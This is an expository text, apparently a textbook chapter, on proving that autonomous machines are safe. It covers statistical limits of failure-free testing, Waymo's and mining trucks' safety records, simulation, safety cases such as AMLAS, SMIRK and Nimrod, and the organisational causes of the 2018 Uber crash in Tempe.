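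The scores are probably somewhat too low. The language model that did the scoring was instructed to reject any criterion without clear support in the paper. Experts checked its scores for three models and found that it had missed 23% of the criteria they accepted. For Gemini Robotics 1.5, however, the expert also gave a total of 18. Researchers have little reason to document matters such as compliance in their papers, so some models may be better than their papers suggest. A warehouse owner would still need evidence on those matters before letting one of these models work beside people.

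## How much testing and experience can prove

If engineers cannot prove that a learned controller is safe, a company may cite the controller's record instead. A year of driving without hitting anyone is evidence that the example truck is safe, but weaker evidence than most people would expect.

### The bound for failure-free operation

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through T hours without one is

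e^(−λT)

Engineers commonly rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T, which is very nearly

λ = 3/T

If a truck runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, its rate of such failures is below 3/T with 95% confidence. This means that a truck with a higher rate would pass the same test less than one time in twenty.

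The performance level chosen earlier for the truck's person detection, PL d, allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that takes 3 million hours without a failure. If 100 trucks each run 5,000 hours a year (a busier schedule than the 4,000 hours assumed earlier), they reach 3 million hours in six years. Demonstrating a limit of one failure per ten million hours would take them sixty years, which is longer than the trucks would be in service.

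A single failure raises the bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the fleet would need nine and a half years instead of six. The test also rejects many trucks that are good enough. A truck that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of running 3 million hours without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance.

### What an update does to the record

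The calculation assumes that the software stays the same throughout. If the company retrains the controller every month, each version accumulates about 42,000 hours across the fleet. A month without a dangerous failure then shows only that the failure rate is below 1 in 14,000 hours, a bound about 70 times the limit for PL d.

Operating hours from earlier versions count as evidence for a new version only if engineers have another reason to believe it is no worse. Retraining that helps a network recognise reflective jackets could make it worse at recognising people who are kneeling. The laser scanner and brake circuit don't change when the controller does, so engineers can keep adding hours to their record.

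The hours also have to resemble the truck's future work. A truck that runs all night in empty aisles adds many hours to its record without testing its person detection. If the fleet moves to a warehouse with narrower aisles, the old record becomes less relevant, even if the software is identical.

Failures must also be independent, but trucks with the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If nobody wears a reflective jacket for six years, the 3 million hours provide no evidence about how the trucks respond to reflective jackets, however many trucks the company runs.

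Finally, someone has to notice the failures. If the scanner misses a picker and she steps out of the way, the log may record an ordinary trip. A second sensor that records every person near the truck would catch some of these misses.

### Why testing cannot reach the highest targets

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a much stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system with that failure rate runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Even 10,000 copies running day and night would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

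Butler and Finelli examined whether programmers could shorten testing by fixing faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up in testing.

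The exception is a slow system that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.3 years. At one input a minute it takes 1,900 years, so this testing is impractical even for a controller that adjusts a valve once a minute.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an observer who begins with no idea of the failure rate and then sees T hours without a failure. If she treated every rate as equally likely at the start, her estimate of the chance of another T clean hours is

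T / (T + T) = 1/2

After six clean years, therefore, she has only even odds that the next six will also be clean. To be more confident, she needs other evidence, such as a simple design or a proof, which engineers can combine with the record in a safety case.

Counting failures can still be useful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that where it can be quantified, a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli use their term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million hours. The truck's limit at PL d is ten times higher, at one in a million hours, so a large fleet with stable protective hardware could plausibly show that the limit is met.

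### The 275 million miles

The best-known application of the bound is to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

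Cars that sometimes fail need far more miles:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove vehicles are safe before release through test driving alone. Road injuries are about 70 times as common as road deaths, so a company can estimate its vehicles' injury rate much sooner than their death rate.

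The larger figures have a technical weakness. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all used a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. For a car 80% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's simplest formula for proving an improvement gives about 78 million miles. This can't be right, because even a perfect record over 78 million miles is too short to show that a car merely matches human drivers. (They do say that the approximation needs more than 30 expected failures. Such a car would be expected to cause 0.17 deaths over that distance.)

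An exact count avoids the problem. The distance needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles depends on how many fatal crashes happen along the way:

| Fatal crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

### What driverless cars have recorded

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its crash rates are far below those of human drivers:

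| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports, regardless of who was at fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police records and mileage from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its own cars and human drivers. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

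Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on it. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

The peer-reviewed results cover fewer miles. In 2024, Waymo's researchers published a comparison with human drivers over 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes. They published another in 2025, over 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that this later study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The 2026 paper compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars and human drivers. Because it does not use mileage, it covers every company that reports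 crashes but cannot give a crash rate for any of them. Its results are consistent with Waymo's.

The best outside check on Waymo's crash record is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They read accounts of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Counting only the crashes that met that test, Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives the distance driven as about 50 million miles and the reduction in injury crashes as 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

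Results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different kinds of crash and Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the busy areas where its cars spend most of their time. A company applying either figure to a new city should still expect a wide range of results.

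Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. The reduction was still 90% against recent cars with modern driver assistance, which suggests that the age of ordinary cars explains little of the gap. Waymo worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on the research, so it is not fully independent.

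### The disputes over the comparison

Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete, partly because robotaxis often drive empty between passengers, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which airbags deployed have fallen by 82%, the same as injury crashes, which is a good answer to the objection.

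Other differences are harder to remove. Waymo cannot leave drunk and distracted drivers out of the benchmark, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Police records, insurance claims and an outside study all show large reductions in injuries on the streets where Waymo drives, and no known flaw in the comparison is big enough to cancel them. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, considers the case for robotaxis unproven and thinks there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Zipper is right about deaths but too sceptical about injuries on those streets.

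### Whether the fatality question has an answer

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths in those miles. Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him.

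Waymo's robotaxis have been in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, which puts the upper bound on their fatal crash rate at 6.3 / 271.3 million, or about 2.3 per 100 million miles. That is twice the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, so on this record the cars could still be deadlier than human drivers. Neither death appears to have been the robotaxi's fault, but human death rates include such crashes too. Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately.

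The fleet may not have driven enough miles for some time. Quartz reported a total of just over 220 million through March, so the fleet was adding about 17 million a month. At that pace, it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027. But if fatal crashes continued at the same rate, about two more would happen by then, and a total of four would raise the requirement to 840 million.

The serious injury figures are somewhat encouraging. They imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. A car that avoids nearly all serious injuries would probably not cause more deaths than human drivers do, though a rare fault at high speed could have that effect.

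Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because separate totals would be too small for firm conclusions. Even a clear result on deaths would therefore describe an average of past versions. If the whole fleet ran one release unchanged for a month, it would drive about 17 million miles, which is plenty for assessing injuries but a sixteenth of the minimum needed to assess deaths.

### Driverless haul trucks

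Driverless haul trucks have worked in mines for longer than robotaxis have worked in cities, but the trucks' published safety record is much harder to interpret. Rio Tinto began using them in Western Australia in 2008. In 2018 it reported that they had moved a billion tonnes of ore and waste without any injury attributed to them. Tonnes moved are a poor measure of exposure to risk, and whether an injury is attributed to the trucks can depend on judgement.

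Rio Tinto had about 80 driverless trucks there at the time. If each ran 6,000 hours a year, a year without injuries would show that the injury rate was below 1 in 160,000 truck hours. Even that rate might make the trucks look safer than they are, because a mine keeps most people away from them. A better denominator would be the number of times a driverless truck came close to a person or a vehicle with a driver. Mining companies don't normally publish that figure.

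Three collisions in Western Australia show what can go wrong:

- In August 2014, a driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine turned at a junction into the path of a water cart. The cart's driver did not know the truck's planned route and escaped with minor injuries. The state regulator also blamed the way the mine managed changes to the roads in its control system.
- In February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine hit a stationary one at low speed, reportedly after a wireless outage. Fortescue denied that the autonomous system had failed.
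- In March 2019, two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar after heavy rain.

An outdated road plan, a lost connection or a wet road can cause a truck to fail even when its driving software works as designed. Most of these trucks also follow programmed routes, so their record provides little evidence about learned controllers.

Western Australian mines must report some dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, so near misses reach the regulator. But a count of near misses is hard to use, because it can rise when a mine buys more trucks, when its staff become more willing to report, or when the trucks become more dangerous. The regulator's accounts of individual incidents give causes but not how many hours the trucks ran, so nobody can use them to calculate an incident rate or to compare driverless trucks fairly with trucks that have drivers.

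### Staged tests

Engineers learn nothing about rare dangers from most hours of ordinary driving, so they can learn faster by staging the dangerous event. Suppose a picker steps out close in front of one of the example trucks once every 1,000 truck hours. If the truck fails to stop in time in fewer than one in 1,000 of these cases, this hazard causes less than one failure per million truck hours.

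The same bound applies to trials as to hours, so 3,000 staged step-outs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. With a dummy on a rail and one trial every five minutes, that takes 250 hours instead of 3 million. The company could repeat the whole series after every major update.

The result depends on the estimate that pickers step out once every 1,000 hours. If they actually step out every 100 hours, the failure rate could be ten times higher than the company thinks. The dummies also need to vary in clothing, posture and direction as much as real pickers do, and the trials need to include dusty lenses and worn brakes. Step-out trials provide no evidence about pallets falling off the forks, however many are run.

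### Simulation as evidence

Simulation allows far more trials than a test hall, without risking injury. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic, including dangerous situations its users have not scripted. The researchers used it to test the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. After about 6,000 runs, they estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the rate they give for an average human driver.

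An estimate that bad is useful even if it is off by a factor of ten, because it shows that the planner was far from ready for the road in that form. A good result would have meant much less, because the test left out every perception failure. The simulator gave the planner perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects. Even if the planner had never crashed in the simulator, a camera network could still have missed a pedestrian on the road.

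Waymo researchers used simulation to study fatal crashes without waiting for new ones. They reconstructed crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with the robotaxi's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are strong results for human mistakes, but they don't cover mistakes that only a machine would make, such as driving off with a pedestrian under the car.

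Engineers have to check a simulator against the real machine before they rely on it. For the example truck, they can start with physics, such as stopping distance. If the simulator predicts 1.6 m and a loaded truck on the real floor takes 1.9 m, the simulator makes the truck look safer than it is. They can then compare sensor readings, since a simulated scanner may never produce the stray reflections that a real one picks up from shrink-wrap. The simulator should also reproduce known accidents, and the software under test should make the same errors in simulation as in the warehouse.

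Staged tests can check the predicted failure rates, but not when those rates are very low. Suppose the simulator predicts that the truck will hit the dummy in 1% of step-outs. In 300 real trials, engineers should see about three hits, and twelve would show that something was wrong. If the simulator predicts one hit in 100,000, they will probably see none, but they would also probably see none if the true rate were one in 1,000.

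After release, a company can extend the check with fleet data. It can use the simulator to predict how often its trucks will brake hard or come within half a metre of someone over the next three months, then compare the prediction with the logs. These events are common enough to count. If the prediction is wrong, engineers have good reason to distrust the simulator's injury estimates, though a correct prediction of hard braking doesn't guarantee that those estimates are right.

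## The safety case

A company that wants to run the example truck may have brake measurements, staged trials, a year of operating records and a certificate for the scanner. A safety case combines this evidence into an argument that the truck is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) say in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that the argument should also be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

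A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the truck stops before it reaches anyone in its path". The evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as 200 measured stops. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. It is easy to leave out because it often seems obvious, but 200 perfect stops on a dry floor don't support a claim about stopping on a wet one.

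Other safety documents have narrower purposes than a safety case. A test report records what happened in a test. A certificate records that an assessor checked a product against a standard, so a scanner's certificate doesn't show whether the builder mounted the scanner too high. A risk register lists hazards and the action planned for each, but it doesn't have to explain why those actions are enough. A safety case can use all three as evidence.

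### A small case for the example truck

The top claim is that the truck is acceptably safe for moving pallets between the shelves and the loading dock of one named warehouse. It applies only within these operating limits:

- speeds up to 2 m/s in open aisles and 1 m/s past rack ends, where someone may step out
- a dry, level floor and pallets of up to 1,000 kg
- light from the present lamps, between 200 and 500 lux
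- trained staff only in the aisles

The engineers then match each hazard on their list to a sub-claim. Three of the sub-claims might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety layer:** the scanner, which looks 4 m ahead, and the brakes stop the truck before it reaches anyone walking towards it | An assessment at PL d and 200 measured stops with a full load | Oil on the floor |
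| **Learned perception:** the camera network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who lean out of a rack above the scanner's beam | 3,000 staged trials with dummies and no misses | Low sun through the dock door, if every trial took place at midday |
| **Human procedures:** workers lock off the power before they clear a jam | Training records and 100 unannounced observations | A night shift that skips the lockout, if observers came only by day |

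Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater. If oil cuts the truck's braking to 1.5 m/s², the gap it needs from an approaching picker grows from 3.68 m to about 4.5 m, which is more than the scanner covers. The builder could lengthen the scanner's field, lower the truck's speed or show that oil cannot get into the aisles.

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, says engineers should consider defeaters so thoroughly that no new information could change their assessment. No truck builder could be sure of meeting that standard, but it gives them a reason to keep looking for defeaters. They also need to check whether the sub-claims are enough to support the top claim. If nobody listed the hazard of a pallet sliding off the forks onto a picker, all three sub-claims could be true and it could still happen.

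### When the lamps or the software change

If the owner replaces the warehouse lamps with LEDs, the truck itself hasn't changed, but it is now outside its operating limits, so the top claim no longer covers it. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example, a self-driving car whose pedestrian detection works only in daylight. The car monitors the light and hands control to a human driver when it gets too dark.

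The truck could likewise slow down when a sensor reads less than 200 lux. But some LEDs flicker too fast for people to notice and leave dark bands across camera images, and the sensor would not detect this because the average brightness is unchanged. The company therefore has to repeat the camera trials under the new lamps, or stop relying on the camera until it does.

The scanner supplies its own laser light, so most of the evidence for it still applies. However, the choice of PL d rested on the assumption that pickers in an open aisle would see the truck coming and step aside. If the new lamps leave dark patches, that assumption fails too, and the scanner may need to meet PL e. Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, which does not show how one factor can weaken several branches, a problem Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) warn about in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety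 Case Argument*.

After a model update, the maker has to repeat the 3,000 trials, because they tested the old network. Repeating them takes the 250 hours calculated earlier, so a maker that updates the network every month would be testing for about a third of the time. The maker may also need new test images, because the old network's failures are no longer an independent test if developers used them to train the new one.

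### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins and colleagues developed AMLAS at the University of York as a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, and each ends with a written argument based on a template. For the truck's camera network, they would work as follows:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the truck's safety requirements the network has to meet, allowing for what the scanner and the staff already do. Here, it has to detect people leaning out of racks.
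2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into measurable targets for performance and robustness, such as a maximum share of missed people and a maximum position error in any permitted lighting. Experts or simulations then check that a network meeting these targets would make the truck safe.
3. **Data.** They specify data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and divide it into three sets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for independent verification. Completeness is hard to achieve. In the guidance's example of 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction produce 16,856 combinations.
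4. **Model learning.** Developers train several candidate networks, test them and record why they chose one. The choice can involve a compromise, for example between missed people and needless stops.
5. **Verification.** A separate team tries to make the network fail, using data that the developers have never seen. It can also use formal proofs.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network on the truck and test the whole machine in realistic scenarios. They list the errors they expect from the network, show that the truck stays safe when these occur, and monitor the assumptions behind the case. They repeat this stage for every update.

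AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the requirements for the whole machine as given. If the hazard analysis overlooked falling pallets, using AMLAS is unlikely to correct the omission. AMLAS is also designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before use, so it suits the network behind the truck's camera better than a controller trained by trial and reward.

### UL 4600

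UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. It was developed mainly for driverless road vehicles, and Koopman was its principal author. The standard requires a safety case but sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no design. It lists many topics that the case must address, including sensor faults, maintenance, misuse and people who behave unexpectedly. A builder can leave out some topics after explaining why they don't apply.

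These lists help the builder's team find hazards it would not have thought of, but only those that someone else has already identified. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim still holds once the product is in use.

### A published case and the faults in it

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for a learned component, the neural network that detects pedestrians for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues believed this was the first full use of AMLAS by people other than its developers, although the developers had given them a workshop. Even for simple country roads, the case needed 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

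In the independent verification, the network raised false alarms in 0.21% of images within 80 m, about twice the permitted 0.1%. A filter that rejects unfamiliar objects cut the rate to 0.015%. The filter could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so the team switched it off for anything nearer than 10 m.

But the filter also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 m, the share of pedestrians missed rose from 0.18% to 3.2%. This still met the requirement, which allowed 7%. A breakdown of the results at all distances shows that nearly all the additional misses were images of men:

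| Images missed | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 54 | 2,600 |
| Women | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Borg and colleagues discussed children and partly hidden pedestrians in their summary of SMIRK's errors, but not the men. They concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

The braking tests had a similar weakness, because they required only that emergency braking start. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them, once at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. Both runs passed. Perhaps no braking system could have prevented these collisions, but in that case the operating limits should exclude such situations or another safeguard should deal with them.

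Borg and colleagues published their results in enough detail for outsiders to find these problems. They did not compare AMLAS with another method, so the study cannot show whether ordinary testing would have found the same faults.

### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not prevented the accident.

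*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Ministry of Defence outsourced the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft to the manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the one that proved fatal, were still unresolved or inadequately controlled.

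Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as explaining that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Because of that assumption, the safety case became a paperwork exercise, and the people preparing it missed the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", because the people writing them argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe. He still called safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter, writing them in-house and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role.

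### Leveson's objections

Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, opposes basing regulation on safety cases. She explained why in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her reasons in *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who sets out to show that the truck is safe will notice the 3,000 successful trials before wondering who chose the time of day for them. Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias.

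She also doubts that regulators could judge every kind of argument a company might submit, or afford the staff to do so. She wrote that Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. In her experience, some American companies wanted safety cases as a way to avoid strict procedures. She prefers detailed rules based on past accidents, and points out that civil aviation has an excellent safety record without safety cases.

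Rules of that kind suit the truck's scanner and brakes, because engineers have decades of experience with such parts. They have much less experience on which to base rules for a camera network, so its builder has to explain why a particular set of tests is enough. Tracy White, who works with safety cases under a regulator, noted in the same discussion that a company following prescribed steps can report having completed them without explaining why they are sufficient for its own project. The two approaches can also work together. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* notes that British and Australian offshore regulators use both.

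### Ways to counter the bias

Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case system, agrees that confirmation bias is a problem and relies on regulators to challenge each case rigorously. This works only if the reviewer does more than follow the argument from top to bottom. It is better to have someone argue from the same evidence that the truck will injure a picker this year. Someone doing this for SMIRK would have had good reason to ask which pedestrians the filter rejected.

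Engineers can also record every defeater in the case, with its answer or a note that it is still open. The truck's case would then show that nobody had tested the camera in low sun. This helps only if an open defeater can delay approval, which depends on who signs the case. The Nimrod's unresolved risks did not stop officials from accepting its safety case.

Indicators measured in service provide a check that depends less on judgements made before launch. The company could compare the truck camera's detections with recordings from a second camera mounted high on the racks. The claim is that the truck's camera misses fewer than one in 1,000 people who lean out, so if it missed five of the first 1,000, the claim would almost certainly be false. The company should decide beforehand how it would respond to such a result, for example by limiting the trucks to 1 m/s, because it will then be under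 pressure to explain the misses away.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

There is no good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, argues that major accidents in the North Sea oil industry stopped after Britain introduced safety cases there. But Britain also changed other things after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, including the regulator, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of those changes. Leveson adds that Britain had a strong safety record long before it used safety cases.

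Her own comparison has similar problems. She wrote in 2011 that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data do not support the claim. Aviation and offshore oil also differ in too many ways for their accident rates to show which form of regulation works better. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, looked for an empirical reason to prefer either form and reached no definitive conclusion.

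There is some evidence that safety cases have benefits other than reducing accidents. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review in which the consultancy Vectra found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. However, the review covered perceived benefits, and companies disagreed about whether the results justified the cost.

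Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They note that companies rarely share their safety cases, that controlled studies are lacking, and that most other safety methods have the same problem. Their assessment carries particular weight because Habli and Hawkins also helped write AMLAS.

Accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases work, but researchers could test whether they help people find faults. They could plant ten known flaws in the design of a truck, then give one group of engineers the truck's safety case and another group only its test reports and risk register. If the first group found more flaws in the same time, that would be better evidence for safety cases than any now available.

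## How organisations take responsibility for technical safeguards

The example truck's safety case relies on a scanner that scans 4 m ahead. Suppose dust keeps setting the scanner off, and a technician who is tired of restarting the truck shortens the scanner's field to 2 m. Every part still works, but the truck can no longer stop before hitting a picker who walks towards it. No device prevents this by itself, so someone has to decide how long the field should be, keep the scanner clean, refuse to shorten the field when deliveries are late, and find out why the scanner trips so often.

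### Compliance, safety management and safety culture

Compliance means following the applicable rules, whether from the law, a standard or the organisation itself. A safety management system is the procedures and assigned duties an organisation uses to find, control and review risk. Safety culture consists of the values, beliefs and habits that people in the organisation have about safety.

If a rule requires a technician to test each truck's scanner every morning, the company complies when the technician does the test and signs the form. Its management system works if someone reads the forms, notices that one truck fails every Monday and can take it out of service. Its culture affects whether the technician reports a failed test when a lorry is waiting at the dock.

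The usual model of a safety management system comes from aviation and has four parts, described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Safety policy sets out methods and responsibilities. Risk management determines which new controls the organisation needs. Safety assurance checks whether existing controls still work, and safety promotion covers training and communication.

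A company can write safety rules without having a safety culture. Kroll and colleagues warn that safety documents can become a ritual, and that a lot of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none. They also argue that managers can't simply install a safety culture, because culture grows out of an organisation's history and power relations. Managers can change who reviews a failed test and what happens to the person who reports it, which is probably a better place to start than a campaign about values.

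### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is unusually useful because it covers the company as well as the car.

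The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 s before the impact, when she was about 107 m away. The software switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. It did not determine that she was in the car's path and that a collision was imminent until 1.2 s before the impact.

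Uber had programmed the system to hold back hard braking for one second in such an emergency. This gave a false alarm time to clear, or the operator time to take over, though the system did not alert her during that second. After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

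Removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, although it has become the best-known detail of the crash, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the emergency began. If the car had started braking at once, within that limit, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

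The Volvo's own emergency braking system could recognise pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked up about one second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

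Each of these facts traces back to a decision at Uber:

| What happened | Decision behind it | Change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not predict that Herzberg would cross | Developers discarded an object's history when its label changed, and left out crossings away from marked places | The software keeps the history and allows for such crossings |
| The system held back hard braking for one second | Uber wanted to avoid needless emergency manoeuvres | Uber removed the delay |
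| It did not brake hard afterwards either | Uber allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision | The system also brakes to soften an impact |
| The Volvo's emergency braking was off | Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems | Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out priorities with Volvo |
| The only operator was looking at her phone | Uber removed the second operator so that it could run more cars, and supervisors rarely checked the videos | Two operators, and a camera that reports inattention to a supervisor |
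| The head of operations also had to act as safety manager | Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager | A separate safety department |

Most of these decisions had a sensible reason. Needless hard braking is dangerous, and in 25 of the unit's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had run into the back of an Uber car. But each decision relied on another safeguard. The software left emergencies to the operator, and Uber then removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people in each test car.

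Uber also had information that it did not use. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from marked crossings. Uber's trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for this, but another part of the company had left such crossings out of the software.

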